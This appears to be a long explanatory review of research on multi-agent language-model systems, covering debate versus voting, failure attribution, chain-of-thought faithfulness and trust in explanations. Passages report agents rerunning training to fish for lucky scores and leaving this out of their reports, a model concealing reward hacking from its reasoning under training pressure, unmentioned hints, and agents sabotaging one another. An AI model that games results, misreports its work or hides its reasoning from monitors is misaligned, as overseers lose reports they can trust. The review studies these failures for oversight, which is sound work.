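In most of the remaining cases, the agent never changed its answer. An explanation that credited every change to the other agents' arguments would therefore usually be wrong, although an agent that sees only an answer may think of its own arguments for it. The other agents' arguments also did not reliably lead to the right answer. Of the 487 agents that needed them, 146 moved from a wrong answer to the right one and 166 moved from the right answer to a wrong one.

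These figures depend heavily on the model. On the same questions, the share of answers that changed without input from peers ranged from 12 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74 percent for Qwen3-Plus.

### What debate adds to a vote

In Hao and colleagues' study, a majority vote on the agents' first answers was right 76.2 percent of the time. This rose to 77.35 percent whether the agents then reconsidered alone or read one another's reasons, though reading the reasons used 57 percent more text.

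Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, also found that most of debate's advantage over a single agent came from having several answers to count. They tested two small models on seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, one agent averaged 72.1 percent, the best form of debate 73.8 percent and a simple vote without debate 76.9 percent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0, 69.9 and 72.4 percent. Debate did better than voting on some benchmarks.

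Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model. Suppose each of five agents has 3 points for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one, and so gives the right answer 60 percent of the time. After a round of debate, each agent adds a point for every answer it has seen, including its own. On average, 3 of the 5 answers are right, so the agent ends up with 6 points for the right answer and 4 for the wrong one, which is still 60 percent. A single debate can raise or lower this chance, but on average it stays the same, which makes the process a martingale.

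The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore argument quality, so it can't show that arguments never help. Hao and colleagues' results suggest that agents do a little better than the model assumes. When at least one peer had the right answer, 33 percent of the agents that were wrong switched to it after seeing their peers' answers. Only 24 percent of the agents that were right switched to a wrong answer, after adjusting for how many peers initially agreed with each agent. But about half of the wrong agents had no peer with the right answer.

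Anyone running a group of agents could use the same method to find out why it reached a decision. They would save each agent's first answer, then repeatedly rerun the agents that changed their minds, sometimes alone, sometimes with the others' answers, and sometimes with both the answers and the reasons. If an agent changes its answer just as often without the reasons, the reasons probably didn't change its mind, though they may still justify the group's conclusion.

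## Finding which language-model agent caused a failure

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its developers want to know what to fix. Failure attribution means finding which agent caused the failure and at which step.

A typical team has a planner that splits the user's request into smaller jobs and assigns them to specialists, such as one agent that browses the web and another that writes and runs code. A checker may review the results. All of these agents may be copies of one language model with different instructions and tools. In most of the systems researchers have studied, one agent acts at a time and posts a message that the others can read before the next one acts.

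Suppose a museum's director asks such a team how many people visited in 2025. The log of the run looks like this:

1. The planner decides to find the visitor figures, add them up and have the checker review the total.
2. The planner tells the analyst to use the 2024 file.
3. The analyst adds up the twelve months in that file and reports 84,000 visitors.
4. The checker, whose job includes comparing the file with the request, approves the total.
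5. The program automatically sends the approved total to the director.

The analyst's arithmetic is right, but the director now has the figure for the wrong year.

### What the record has to contain

This log doesn't show why the planner chose the 2024 file. The planner may have overlooked the year in the request. Or the software that assembles each agent's input may have cut the request short, or given the planner a list of files without the 2025 one. If the software caused the error, rewriting the planner's instructions wouldn't fix it.

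A useful trace must include what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 such traces from failed runs of three systems. Each trace contains the task, the agents' instructions and tools, and the system's design and code. For every step, it also contains the acting agent's complete input, its output and any exchange with a tool. The recording software intercepts traffic between the agents and the language model, so developers can use it without rewriting the agents.

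An earlier benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs but records only what the agents produced. Chen and colleagues found that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21 percent of those failures from the outputs alone. In their own tests, a language model that could search the complete traces named the right agent in 66 percent of failures and the right step in 30 percent. Without the inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 percent. The missing information mattered more for finding the step, which makes sense because an agent's role often indicates which agent is responsible but not which step went wrong.

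Even a complete trace has limits. It includes whatever reasons the agents wrote down, but those may not be the reasons they acted on.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

Who&When looks for a step whose correction would have saved the run. Several steps may pass this test, so the benchmark takes the earliest. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write this as a formula, which in simplified form is

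responsible step = min { i : correcting step i makes the run succeed }

Chen and colleagues instead look for the point of no return:

responsible step = min { t : every possible continuation after step t fails }

In the museum log, choosing the right file at step 2 would have produced the right total, so the planner is at fault under Who&When's definition. But the checker could still have sent the work back after step 2. Failure became inevitable only when the checker approved the total at step 4, so the checker is at fault under the point-of-no-return definition. A program that answered "step 2" would therefore be correct under Who&When's definition but not under the other benchmark's.

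Both answers are useful to a developer, because a better planner would avoid this mistake and a better checker might catch this one and others like it. Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility would give both agents the maximum score, since changing either agent's action would have prevented the wrong answer.

Each definition also requires a judgement that isn't in the formula. If the planner had written "use the 2025 file" at step 1, the run would have succeeded, even though step 1 contained no mistake. Annotators therefore have to decide what counts as a mistake before they can decide what would correct it. The point of no return can instead be too strict. If an agent rather than a program sent the final answer, it might notice the wrong year, perhaps once in a thousand runs, and then failure would not be inevitable even at step 4. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking whose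 job it was to catch the error.

Language models don't always give the same output, so it would be more realistic to measure how much a correction improves the chance of success. Suppose a developer restarts the museum run at step 2 ten times without changing anything, and it succeeds three times. With the right file, it succeeds nine times out of ten. The wrong file clearly matters, but a single successful rerun would have been weak evidence, because the team sometimes gets the answer right even with the wrong file.

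### Asking a language model to find the mistake

Reading a trace can take an expert tens of minutes, so researchers have tried to get language models to do it. The researchers who built Who&When tested three methods:

- **Whole log at once:** the model reads everything and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a decisive mistake.
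- **Halving:** the model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then divides that half again until one step is left.

Reading step by step keeps each question simple, but the model has to judge a mistake before it can see whether another agent corrected it. Halving the log repeatedly takes only seven questions for 128 steps, but one wrong answer rules out the step that caused the failure. If the model picked the correct half 90 percent of the time, it would find that step in only about 48 percent of cases.

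Of the benchmark's 184 logs, 58 come from Magentic-One, a team with fixed roles, and have between 5 and 130 steps. The other 126 come from teams that software assembled for each task, and are mostly shorter. Liao and colleagues give these results for methods that didn't have the correct answer to the original task:

| Method | Right agent, longer logs | Right step, longer logs | Right agent, shorter logs | Right step, shorter logs |
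|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12% | 4% | 29% | 19% |
| Whole log at once | 48% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| Step by step | 34% | 7% | 28% | 18% |
| Halving | 36% | 7% | 30% | 17% |

Reading the whole log helped the model find the agent that caused the failure, but on the shorter logs all three methods found the faulty step slightly less often than guessing would have.

Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five of them directly, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models identified the right step in 43 to 52 percent of the shorter logs and 25 to 39 percent of the longer ones. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 63 shorter and 28 longer logs, about half the benchmark, so a single longer log changes a score by almost four points. The sample is too small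 to rank the five models, but large enough to show that they have improved on the 2025 results.

Zheng and colleagues nevertheless argue that capability isn't the main obstacle. They trained probes on the activations of seven small models reading the logs. On the shorter logs, the probes found the right step 37 to 48 percent of the time, compared with 11 to 24 percent for the best way of prompting each model. They call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". They then located parts of each model that tended to focus on the faulty step and strengthened those parts' influence on the model's answer, which raised accuracy to between 22 and 38 percent.

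The second result supports their argument, because the model itself gave the better answers. The probes are less convincing, because they were trained on labelled logs from the same benchmark. If mistakes tend to occur early, or in the planner's messages, a probe could do well by learning that pattern, even if the model had not identified the mistake.

Early mistakes are also the hardest for language models to find. An early misunderstanding can look reasonable until another agent acts on it. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Magentic-One, accuracy was 8 percent for mistakes in the first third of the run, 19 percent in the middle and 52 percent at the end. But most of Magentic-One's decisive mistakes came early, when the planner was dividing up the task.

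Chen and colleagues also let an attribution program test its guess by rerunning the system from the suspected step. This raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, or about seven more of the 220 failures. The gain is small, but the program mostly tested single steps, which it chose by reading the trace. If the step with the real mistake wasn't among them, the reruns could rule out the chosen steps but couldn't identify the right one.

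### Following an error through the log

A log lists steps in order, but the order doesn't show which steps influenced one another. Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, uses a language model to reconstruct those connections. In the museum example, it would work like this:

1. It works out from the request what a correct answer needs, here the total for 2025, and finds the step where the wrong answer appears.
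2. It builds a graph of who used whose information. The total at step 3 came from the file chosen at step 2.
3. It traces the graph backwards from the wrong answer, then goes forwards again and marks where an error began, where agents passed it on and where anyone corrected it.
4. It picks up to two suspects from this graph.
5. For each suspect, it judges whether a small repair at that step would have saved the run, and chooses between those that pass.

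The error starts at step 2, and the analyst only passes it on, so EMFA should name the planner.

EMFA also checks separately for loops, because tracing information backwards from the final answer could miss them. If two agents repeat the same failed web search for forty steps, for example, the answer may not depend on any one of those searches. EMFA looks for the step that started the repetition or kept it going, and adds at most two more suspects.

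With GPT-4o, EMFA found the right step in 32.8 percent of the longer logs and 50 percent of the shorter ones. The previous best method found it in 29.3 and 45.6 percent, so EMFA succeeded on about two more of the longer logs and six more of the shorter ones. Removing the search for loops lowered accuracy on the shorter logs to 33.3 percent. Removing the information graph lowered accuracy to 13.5 percent on the shorter logs and 1.7 percent on the longer ones.

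This puts GPT-4o, a model from 2024, roughly level with the 2026 models that Zheng and colleagues tested without such a procedure. It isn't clear that newer models would benefit as much. Three newer open-weight models did worse than GPT-4o when Liao and colleagues used them to run EMFA.

EMFA uses a language model to judge whether a repair would have saved the run, without rerunning anything. Liao and colleagues defend this on the grounds that Who&When's labels also come from experts' judgement. That makes the method a fair way to predict the labels, but a developer would still need to make the repair and see whether it works.

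### Learning from planted mistakes

Expert labels are expensive, so some researchers create failures whose cause they already know. *AgenTracer* labels failed runs by replaying them with changes and by inserting faults, then trains a small model on these labels. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly, then inserts a fault. This method has produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes.

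A model trained on planted faults may do worse on natural ones. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *ASCon*, trained a small model on AgenTracer's data. On new runs from the same collection, it found the right agent 81 percent of the time and the right step 63 percent of the time. On Who&When, without retraining, those figures fell to 46 and 20 percent. The drop may be due partly to differences in the teams and tasks, as well as to the planted faults.

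The small model's predictions were still useful to a larger model. When Jiang and colleagues gave them to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22 to 43 percent, much higher than either model scored alone.

### What kinds of mistakes teams make

"The planner, step 2" locates the failure but doesn't describe what went wrong. MAST (2025) lists 14 kinds of multi-agent failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and missing or inadequate checking. Approving the 2024 total belongs to the last group. If the analyst had noticed the wrong year and not mentioned it, that would have been a breakdown between agents. If nobody had told the checker to compare the file with the request, the fault would have been in the design.

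*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST drew on more than 1,600 traces and that poor coordination and design did as much harm as mistakes by individual models. It also describes a study of about 10,000 single-agent runs in which a badly specified plan did more damage than having no plan.

Chen and colleagues' results seem different. In their data, agents that browse websites, edit code or otherwise deal with the outside world caused roughly half or more of the failures, and planners caused 18 to 29 percent. But their benchmark assigns every failure to one component, so it cannot count faults in the team's design separately. If a browsing agent fails because its designer gave it the wrong tool, the failure may still be recorded as the agent's.

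Programs are much worse at identifying the type of failure than the agent responsible. Jiang and colleagues tested a trained model on a collection with 14 failure types, using a score that penalises both missed faults and false alarms, where 100 is perfect. The model scored 86 for identifying faulty agents, 38 for identifying failure types, and 32 for matching each agent with the right type. On Who&When, it scored only 7 for failure types. Developers can't yet rely on such a program to identify what needs repair.

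### Failures with more than one culprit, or none

The single responsible step is partly a convention, since several steps in a run may satisfy Who&When's definition.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts examined 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had caused the failure. The experts differed in up to about 60 percent of cases. In one example, two analysts blamed different steps because one expected the agents to begin by searching the web, while the other thought they could begin by writing code. The paper proposes keeping all the experts' answers and reasons, and ranking the steps by how many experts chose them, so that developers could start with the faults that everyone recognises.

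They also found that language models, when asked several times, identified many of the steps that different experts had chosen. They concluded that earlier benchmarks made the models look worse than they are. This is plausible, since the museum log shows how a reasonable answer can count as wrong. But any model will score better with several tries and several acceptable answers, so higher scores don't by themselves show that the models understand failures well.

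The experts' disagreement may also depend on their instructions. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on which strategy was correct. Chen and colleagues' annotators had complete traces and a definition of the responsible step. Before they discussed the difficult cases, their agreement was 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two studies measured agreement differently, but shared definitions and fuller records probably prevent some disagreements.

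Other failures have no single agent for experts to blame. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to share a job-processing system. With no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Correcting one agent would have left all the others flooding the system, so under Who&When's definition there might be no responsible step. One request may have made the failure unavoidable, but the agent that sent it was doing the same as the others.

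In another of Anthropic's experiments, four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but the agents also each held separate information that, when combined, pointed to the right one. Groups built on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups built on other models 17 to 36 percent. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Every message in a failed discussion could be true and sensible, because the mistake was that an agent left out information or didn't press it. An investigator could find the omission only by checking what each agent had known, which again requires a record of its inputs.

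Sometimes the people who set the task are at fault. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents began sabotaging each other's work. An investigator could identify the first agent to do so, but that wouldn't explain why the agents were in conflict.

### When the team has a thousand members

Large teams of agents produce much longer traces. *SAFARI* notes that some traces are too long for a language model's input, so it gives the model tools to search a trace and read parts of it.

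*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They wrote about two billion tokens, the pieces of text that language models produce. If a token is about three quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than eleven years of nonstop reading to finish. One program checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

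The agents also used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. A developer could use it to find out which agents had worked on a given part of the proof without reading a thousand separate logs.

Such records can prevent failures as well as explain them. In Anthropic's earlier attempts at the proof, agents lost track of what the others had done and stopped coordinating well. The developers solved this by moving the agents to a platform that showed how the parts of the proof fitted together and which were ready to work on. Zhang and colleagues also report that more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Searching those logs for the agent that made the last request for memory would not have helped, because all the agents were drawing on the same machine.

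Failure attribution doesn't apply to the 1,000-agent run, because the run succeeded. We also can't just reverse the definition and look for the step that caused the success, because a correct answer usually needs many steps to go right, even though one mistake can spoil it. If the planner in the museum example had chosen the 2025 file, the right total would have depended on both that choice and the analyst's arithmetic. In a long proof, thousands of steps may be necessary, and we would learn almost nothing about how the team found it by identifying the earliest one.

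## Whether language-model agents explain themselves truthfully

A language model can write a sensible reason for almost any choice, whatever led to that choice. If the museum team's developer asked the planner why it chose the 2024 file, the planner would probably give such a reason, for example that 2024 was the latest year with complete figures.

Before choosing, the planner may also have written out its reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought. Suppose it wrote "use the latest complete file" and repeated this when the developer asked, but it picked the 2024 file because that file was at the top of the list. The reasoning and the explanation agree, but both are wrong. The developer could discover this by shuffling the list and rerunning the step several times. If the planner keeps choosing whichever file is at the top, the file's position was the real cause.

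Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what actually produced the behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set four conditions for it in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Reversing any step must affect the conclusion. The conclusion must depend only on the stated steps. The explanation must include every important cause, though it needn't describe every computation inside the model. The reasoning must also be sound.

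Soundness doesn't seem to belong on this list. If the planner uses the 2024 file because it wrongly treats the 2025 file as incomplete, an explanation that repeats the mistake is faithful. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't strictly required, because models can reason badly, yet they call the four conditions jointly necessary. A test that marks agents down for being wrong may make them look less faithful than they are.

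### Hints that models use but don't mention

Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking the model a question, then asking again with a hint such as "the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

Barez and colleagues report that in tests Anthropic published in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. In another group's test, R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacked R1's specialised training in reasoning. The training seems to help, but R1's two scores suggest the result also depends on the test. Other researchers have warned that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. The tests can also miss unfaithfulness, since a model that mentioned every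 hint might still leave out other causes of its answer.

Some chains of thought include steps that the model made up to fit an answer. In one case, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. It wrote a derivation ending in 4, but evidence from its activations showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and invented an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach 4. Models also sometimes correct a mistake without mentioning it. For example, a model might calculate a triangle's longest side as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, in the next step.

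Explanations given afterwards can be wrong too. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it partly relied on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it found the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying.

Another test is to delete a step from the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. One model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12". This shows that the model didn't need the step, but it may still have used it when it was there. Barez and colleagues note that models often have several routes to the same answer, so one can take over when another is blocked. If the answer does change, that may be because the edited text is unlike what the model normally writes.

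Many researchers rely on chains of thought anyway. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, and in 21.7 percent of the papers a method or safety argument depended on the written reasoning being faithful. The share was 40 percent among the medical papers, but there were only 35. Chaduvula and colleagues add that agent developers rarely build in checks such as changing a possible cause and rerunning the task.

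### Poker players that give reasons before they bet

In *TriEx*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language-model agents at poker, where a good decision depends on what the other players are likely to do. In Texas Hold'em, each player has two private cards and bets in up to four rounds, while five shared cards appear on the table. The agents used six models, including GPT-4.1-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama-4-Maverick. They played 50 matches of 30 hands each, against one another and against five rule-based players with fixed styles, such as a "maniac" that bets very aggressively with any cards.

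TriEx compares three records of the same decision. Before acting, each agent writes a sentence or two of reasoning, labels its hand as weak, medium or strong, states its goal and attitude to risk, and names any opponent whose style influenced it.

The agent also keeps a profile of every opponent, with scores from 0 to 1 for five traits, including aggressiveness and risk tolerance. It updates the scores after each hand, by at most 0.05 each.

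The last record is an outside check. Fixed rules test each decision against facts about the game, such as the cost of staying in relative to the pot. The six language models also take turns as auditors, reading the agent's reasoning alongside its cards, profiles and bet. For example, if an agent calls itself conservative and then raises by three quarters of the pot, the auditor can give it at most 2 out of 5 for consistency about risk.

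The auditors examined 2,427 decisions. The table shows how often they judged the stated reasoning to be a probable rationalisation.

| Shared cards on the table | Decisions | Flagged by language models | Flagged by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,533 | 31% | 15% |
| Three | 411 | 61% | 27% |
| Four | 291 | 64% | 33% |
| Five | 192 | 65% | 39% |

Overall, the language models flagged 43 percent of the decisions and the rules flagged 21 percent. By the language models' count, DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with 29 percent of its decisions flagged, and GPT-4.1-mini did worst, with 55 percent. The language models flagged 77 percent of high-risk actions and 38 percent of the others.

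Wang and colleagues conclude that agents' reasoning becomes less faithful as decisions become more complex. That may be true, but the audit also penalises agents for being wrong. If an agent calls its hand strong and the game's estimate contradicts this, the auditor must mark it down, and is advised to give a low overall score for any major contradiction. An agent that raised because it overrated its hand would therefore look unfaithful, even if it explained its reason truthfully. A conservative player suddenly betting most of the pot is better evidence of unfaithful reasoning, but the overall figures combine both kinds of mismatch. The rules also flagged every one of the 278 high-risk actions, which account for more than half of the flags. Whether an action is flagged may depend more on the size of the bet than on the explanation.

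By contrast, Barez and colleagues expect chains of thought to be *more* faithful on hard problems, because the model needs the written steps to reach the answer. The two claims may be compatible. TriEx allows an agent only a sentence or two and a few labels, so most of the reasoning behind a hard decision has to happen outside the text.

### Whether the agents act on what they record

The profiles described the opponents fairly well. All six models soon ranked the rule-based players by aggressiveness in roughly the right order, though they disagreed more about the players' tolerance for risk.

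To find out whether the profiles affected play, Wang and colleagues changed a single score, left the rest of the prompt alone and ran the decision again. The new score was

p′ = σ(logit(p) + δ)

where p is the old score, δ is 2.5 or −2.5, logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), and σ turns the result back into a number between 0 and 1. Adding 2.5 multiplies the odds by about 12, so a score of 0.5 becomes 0.92. Subtracting 2.5 makes it 0.08. An opponent of average aggressiveness therefore becomes either a very aggressive one or a very timid one.

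When Wang and colleagues changed the aggressiveness score, the agents departed from their original action in 25.3 percent of cases, averaged over the six models. But the agents also chose differently in 24.6 percent of cases when the researchers reran the unchanged prompt, so almost all of the apparent effect was ordinary randomness.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two rates are similar, but argue that the edits still mattered because nearly 90 percent of the resulting shifts were in the expected direction. Their breakdown by model makes this hard to accept, because for Grok-3-mini, Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-32B, the share of raises moved in the same direction whether the edit made the opponent more aggressive or less.

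An agent could therefore write that it folded because its opponent rarely bluffs, and have a profile that correctly describes the opponent that way, but have folded for another reason. Comparing the explanation with the profile would not reveal this, because the two would agree.

### Reports that leave out the awkward parts

Agents usually finish long jobs by writing a report, and many users will read nothing else. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI in which two agents had to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of that method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's didn't improve performance.

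Their reports gave a better impression. Both agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to get a lucky score. If its scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true mean, so repeating the experiment is enough to produce an apparent improvement.

The transcripts show that both models had recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the results, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both reports described in detail methods that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on.

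A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the human method in training. It scored higher by partly rebuilding that method. It never named the method in its report, but its action log shows that it had searched the code for the method's abbreviation.

Owen and Bye say that most of this wasn't directly untrue, and they don't claim to know whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. Which of these it was hardly matters to someone deciding whether to use the results. The reasoning and actions recorded during the work were much better evidence than the final report, and a reader with only the report would have had to repeat the experiments to find out what was wrong.

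### When training changes what the model writes

A model's written reasoning is useful as evidence only while the model has no incentive to hide things in it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's safety work on a new model, which included studying a training run where a penalty for reward hacking (taking shortcuts to get a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's written reasoning.

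Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, the model used words related to hacking 61 percent less often, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of its hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126, and the number left unmentioned would have risen from 11 to 46. Mentions of hacking would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who counted them would have thought the problem was shrinking.

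In a similar run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty therefore probably caused the model in the other run to stop mentioning it, though both were single runs and the one Google analysed was small. Barez and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier research, where models rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning learned to write it while carrying out harmful strategies.

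Users can't tell from a chain of thought alone whether training has shaped it in this way, so developers would have to tell them. Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work partly outside the usual sequence of steps.

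### Explanation as a conversation

Asking models about themselves can still be useful. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues that language models, unlike older explanation methods, can adapt an explanation to the person who needs it. The model infers what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help them over several turns. The user should also come to understand the model better.

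The museum's director, for example, may only need to know that the total covers 2024 and that a 2025 file exists. The developer might ask what the planner would have done if the files had been in a different order. This is a better question than "why did you choose that file?" because the developer can check the answer by reordering the files.

Zhu and colleagues object that an explanation reached through conversation depends on the questions people happen to ask, which makes it hard to reproduce or compare with others. Developers could reduce this problem by asking several fresh copies of the agent the same questions, although the copies might all give the same false answer.

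People are not good at noticing false details in a pleasant explanation. In *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), a language model explained the behaviour of other agents, and participants chose the explanations they found more helpful. Half of the explanations from one version of the method contained an invented fact or piece of reasoning, but this made no significant difference to how often participants preferred them.

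One remedy is to let a language model conduct the conversation but take the evidence from separate analysis tools. *KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a chat program that rephrases a user's question about a language model, sends it to a suitable tool, and returns an interactive visualisation with an explanation. The program could still misdescribe the result, but the user can check the explanation against the visualisation.

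### Checking what an agent says about itself

The right check depends on the claim. If the planner's explanation is that it compared the 2024 and 2025 files, the log should show whether it opened both. If the explanation is that it chose the 2024 file because the 2025 file was incomplete, the log can show whether it had any evidence that the file was incomplete, but not whether this was its reason. To test the reason, the developer could complete the 2025 file and rerun the choice several times, as with the simulated alternatives for self-driving cars. The developer would also need to rerun the original situation just as often, because without such reruns the poker experiment would have looked like strong evidence that the agents used their profiles.

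Some false accounts will pass both checks. Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of carrying digits was coherent and led to the right answer, and Barez and colleagues think that only evidence from inside a model can expose a hidden shortcut of this kind. Such evidence takes a lot of resources to collect and can be hard to interpret. They therefore suggest training a second model to tell the real causes from a merely plausible account, using pairs of explanations with one of each. Nobody knows yet whether it would detect unfaithful reasoning or only the writing style of the examples.

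### When an unfaithful account is still useful

How much harm an unfaithful account does depends on what someone uses it for. A student can safely learn addition from Haiku's description of carrying digits, but an engineer can't rely on it to predict Haiku's mistakes, because a lookup table would probably produce different errors from carrying.

Barez and colleagues make a similar distinction. They consider an account that leaves out a shortcut incomplete but not false, and useful once someone has checked it. If a model silently corrects an error, its answer may be right even though its written reasoning is wrong. They consider an account that hides a hint's influence actively misleading, because it leads the reader to the wrong cause.

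For monitoring, an incriminating remark in a model's reasoning is more useful than the absence of one. Fable 5's remark about fishing for good results was a good reason to inspect its experiments, however incomplete the rest of its reasoning was. The absence of such a remark would not have shown that the experiments were sound. This is why Barez and colleagues want developers to keep using chains of thought for monitoring and communication, but to report faithfulness tests whenever they present a chain of thought as an explanation.

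A stated plan can be useful even if it gives the wrong reasons. Jang and Sundar recommend that agents explain their plans before they start, so that users can correct mistaken assumptions, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. If the planner had told the director that it was going to use the 2024 file, the director could have stopped it without knowing why it had picked that file.

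## Whether explanations lead people to trust the right systems

Even a truthful explanation is of limited use if it doesn't help people decide when to rely on an agent. Suppose people follow the advice of a reliable rescue team 70 percent of the time and that of a faulty team 60 percent of the time. With explanations, the figures rise to 85 and 80 percent. In a survey, people would probably report more trust in both teams. But they follow the faulty team much more often than before, and the gap has shrunk from 10 percentage points to 5.

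Reported trust is how much people say they trust a system, while reliance is whether they follow its recommendations. Both can differ from warranted trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review, notes that people sometimes rely on an AI they don't trust, for example out of obedience to authority. In one study it covers, assertive wording increased reliance without increasing trust.

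Some researchers have treated trust as a goal in itself. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, write that the information an agent provides should "build trust to ensure its decisions are accepted". They also distinguish a faithful explanation from a justification, which gives reasons why a decision is right but need not reflect how the system made it. If acceptance is the goal, a persuasive justification may work just as well as a faithful explanation.

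### What researchers measure

Rating scales are the easiest measure, but they show only what people think of an explanation or system. Prediction tests check understanding by asking people what an agent will do next or what goal it has. Other studies measure how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice, or how well a person and an agent perform together. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of people solving chess puzzles with help from an agent that explains itself.

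Accuracy in accepting and rejecting advice is the closest of these to warranted trust, but overall accuracy can change even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose people judge 100 pieces of advice, and explanations raise their acceptance of both right and wrong advice by 10 percentage points. If 80 pieces are right, people make 8 more correct judgements and 2 more mistakes, so their accuracy rises by 6 points. If only 20 are right, it falls by 6 points.

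This may explain a result in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026). Explanations increased the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or overrode incorrect advice. The increase was 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation and 3.8 points when it gave a separate one for each kind of data. But the effect of explanations on how often people accepted advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice.

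### Scoring the system instead of the user

An assessor can also check what a system is able to explain without testing any users. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, provide a form for doing this, which covers:

- **Basic information:** whether the assessor has access to the source code, any training data, the developers and trusted experts in the field.
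- **Veracity:** whether explanations reliably match the system's real reasons, and what the developers have done to ensure this.
- **Global explanations:** whether there is an adequate description of how the system works and how well, including its risks and limitations.
- **Local explanations:** which questions the system can answer about particular decisions, such as "why?", "why not?" and "what if?", and whether it uses concepts such as goals and beliefs. The form also asks whether users can tailor the answers or explore them interactively, whether answers indicate confidence and how far they generalise, and whether the system produces them automatically.

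The parts are not combined into a total score, which is sensible because a system can do well on one part and badly on another. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a trip. It could give many kinds of explanation, but they found no information on what, if anything, ensured that the explanations gave the real reasons for its recommendations.

Their multi-agent example is the program that Boggess and colleagues built in 2022 to explain robot teams. They credit the program with summarizing the team's policy and automatically answering three types of question. They match "when do the robots do this?" to the form's question about how to bring about a behaviour, "why don't they?" to "why not?", and "what do they do under these conditions?" to "what if?". They consider the explanations reliable because the program derives them directly from the policy that controls the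 robots.

That seems too generous, because the program describes patterns in what the team does, not the reasons behind them.

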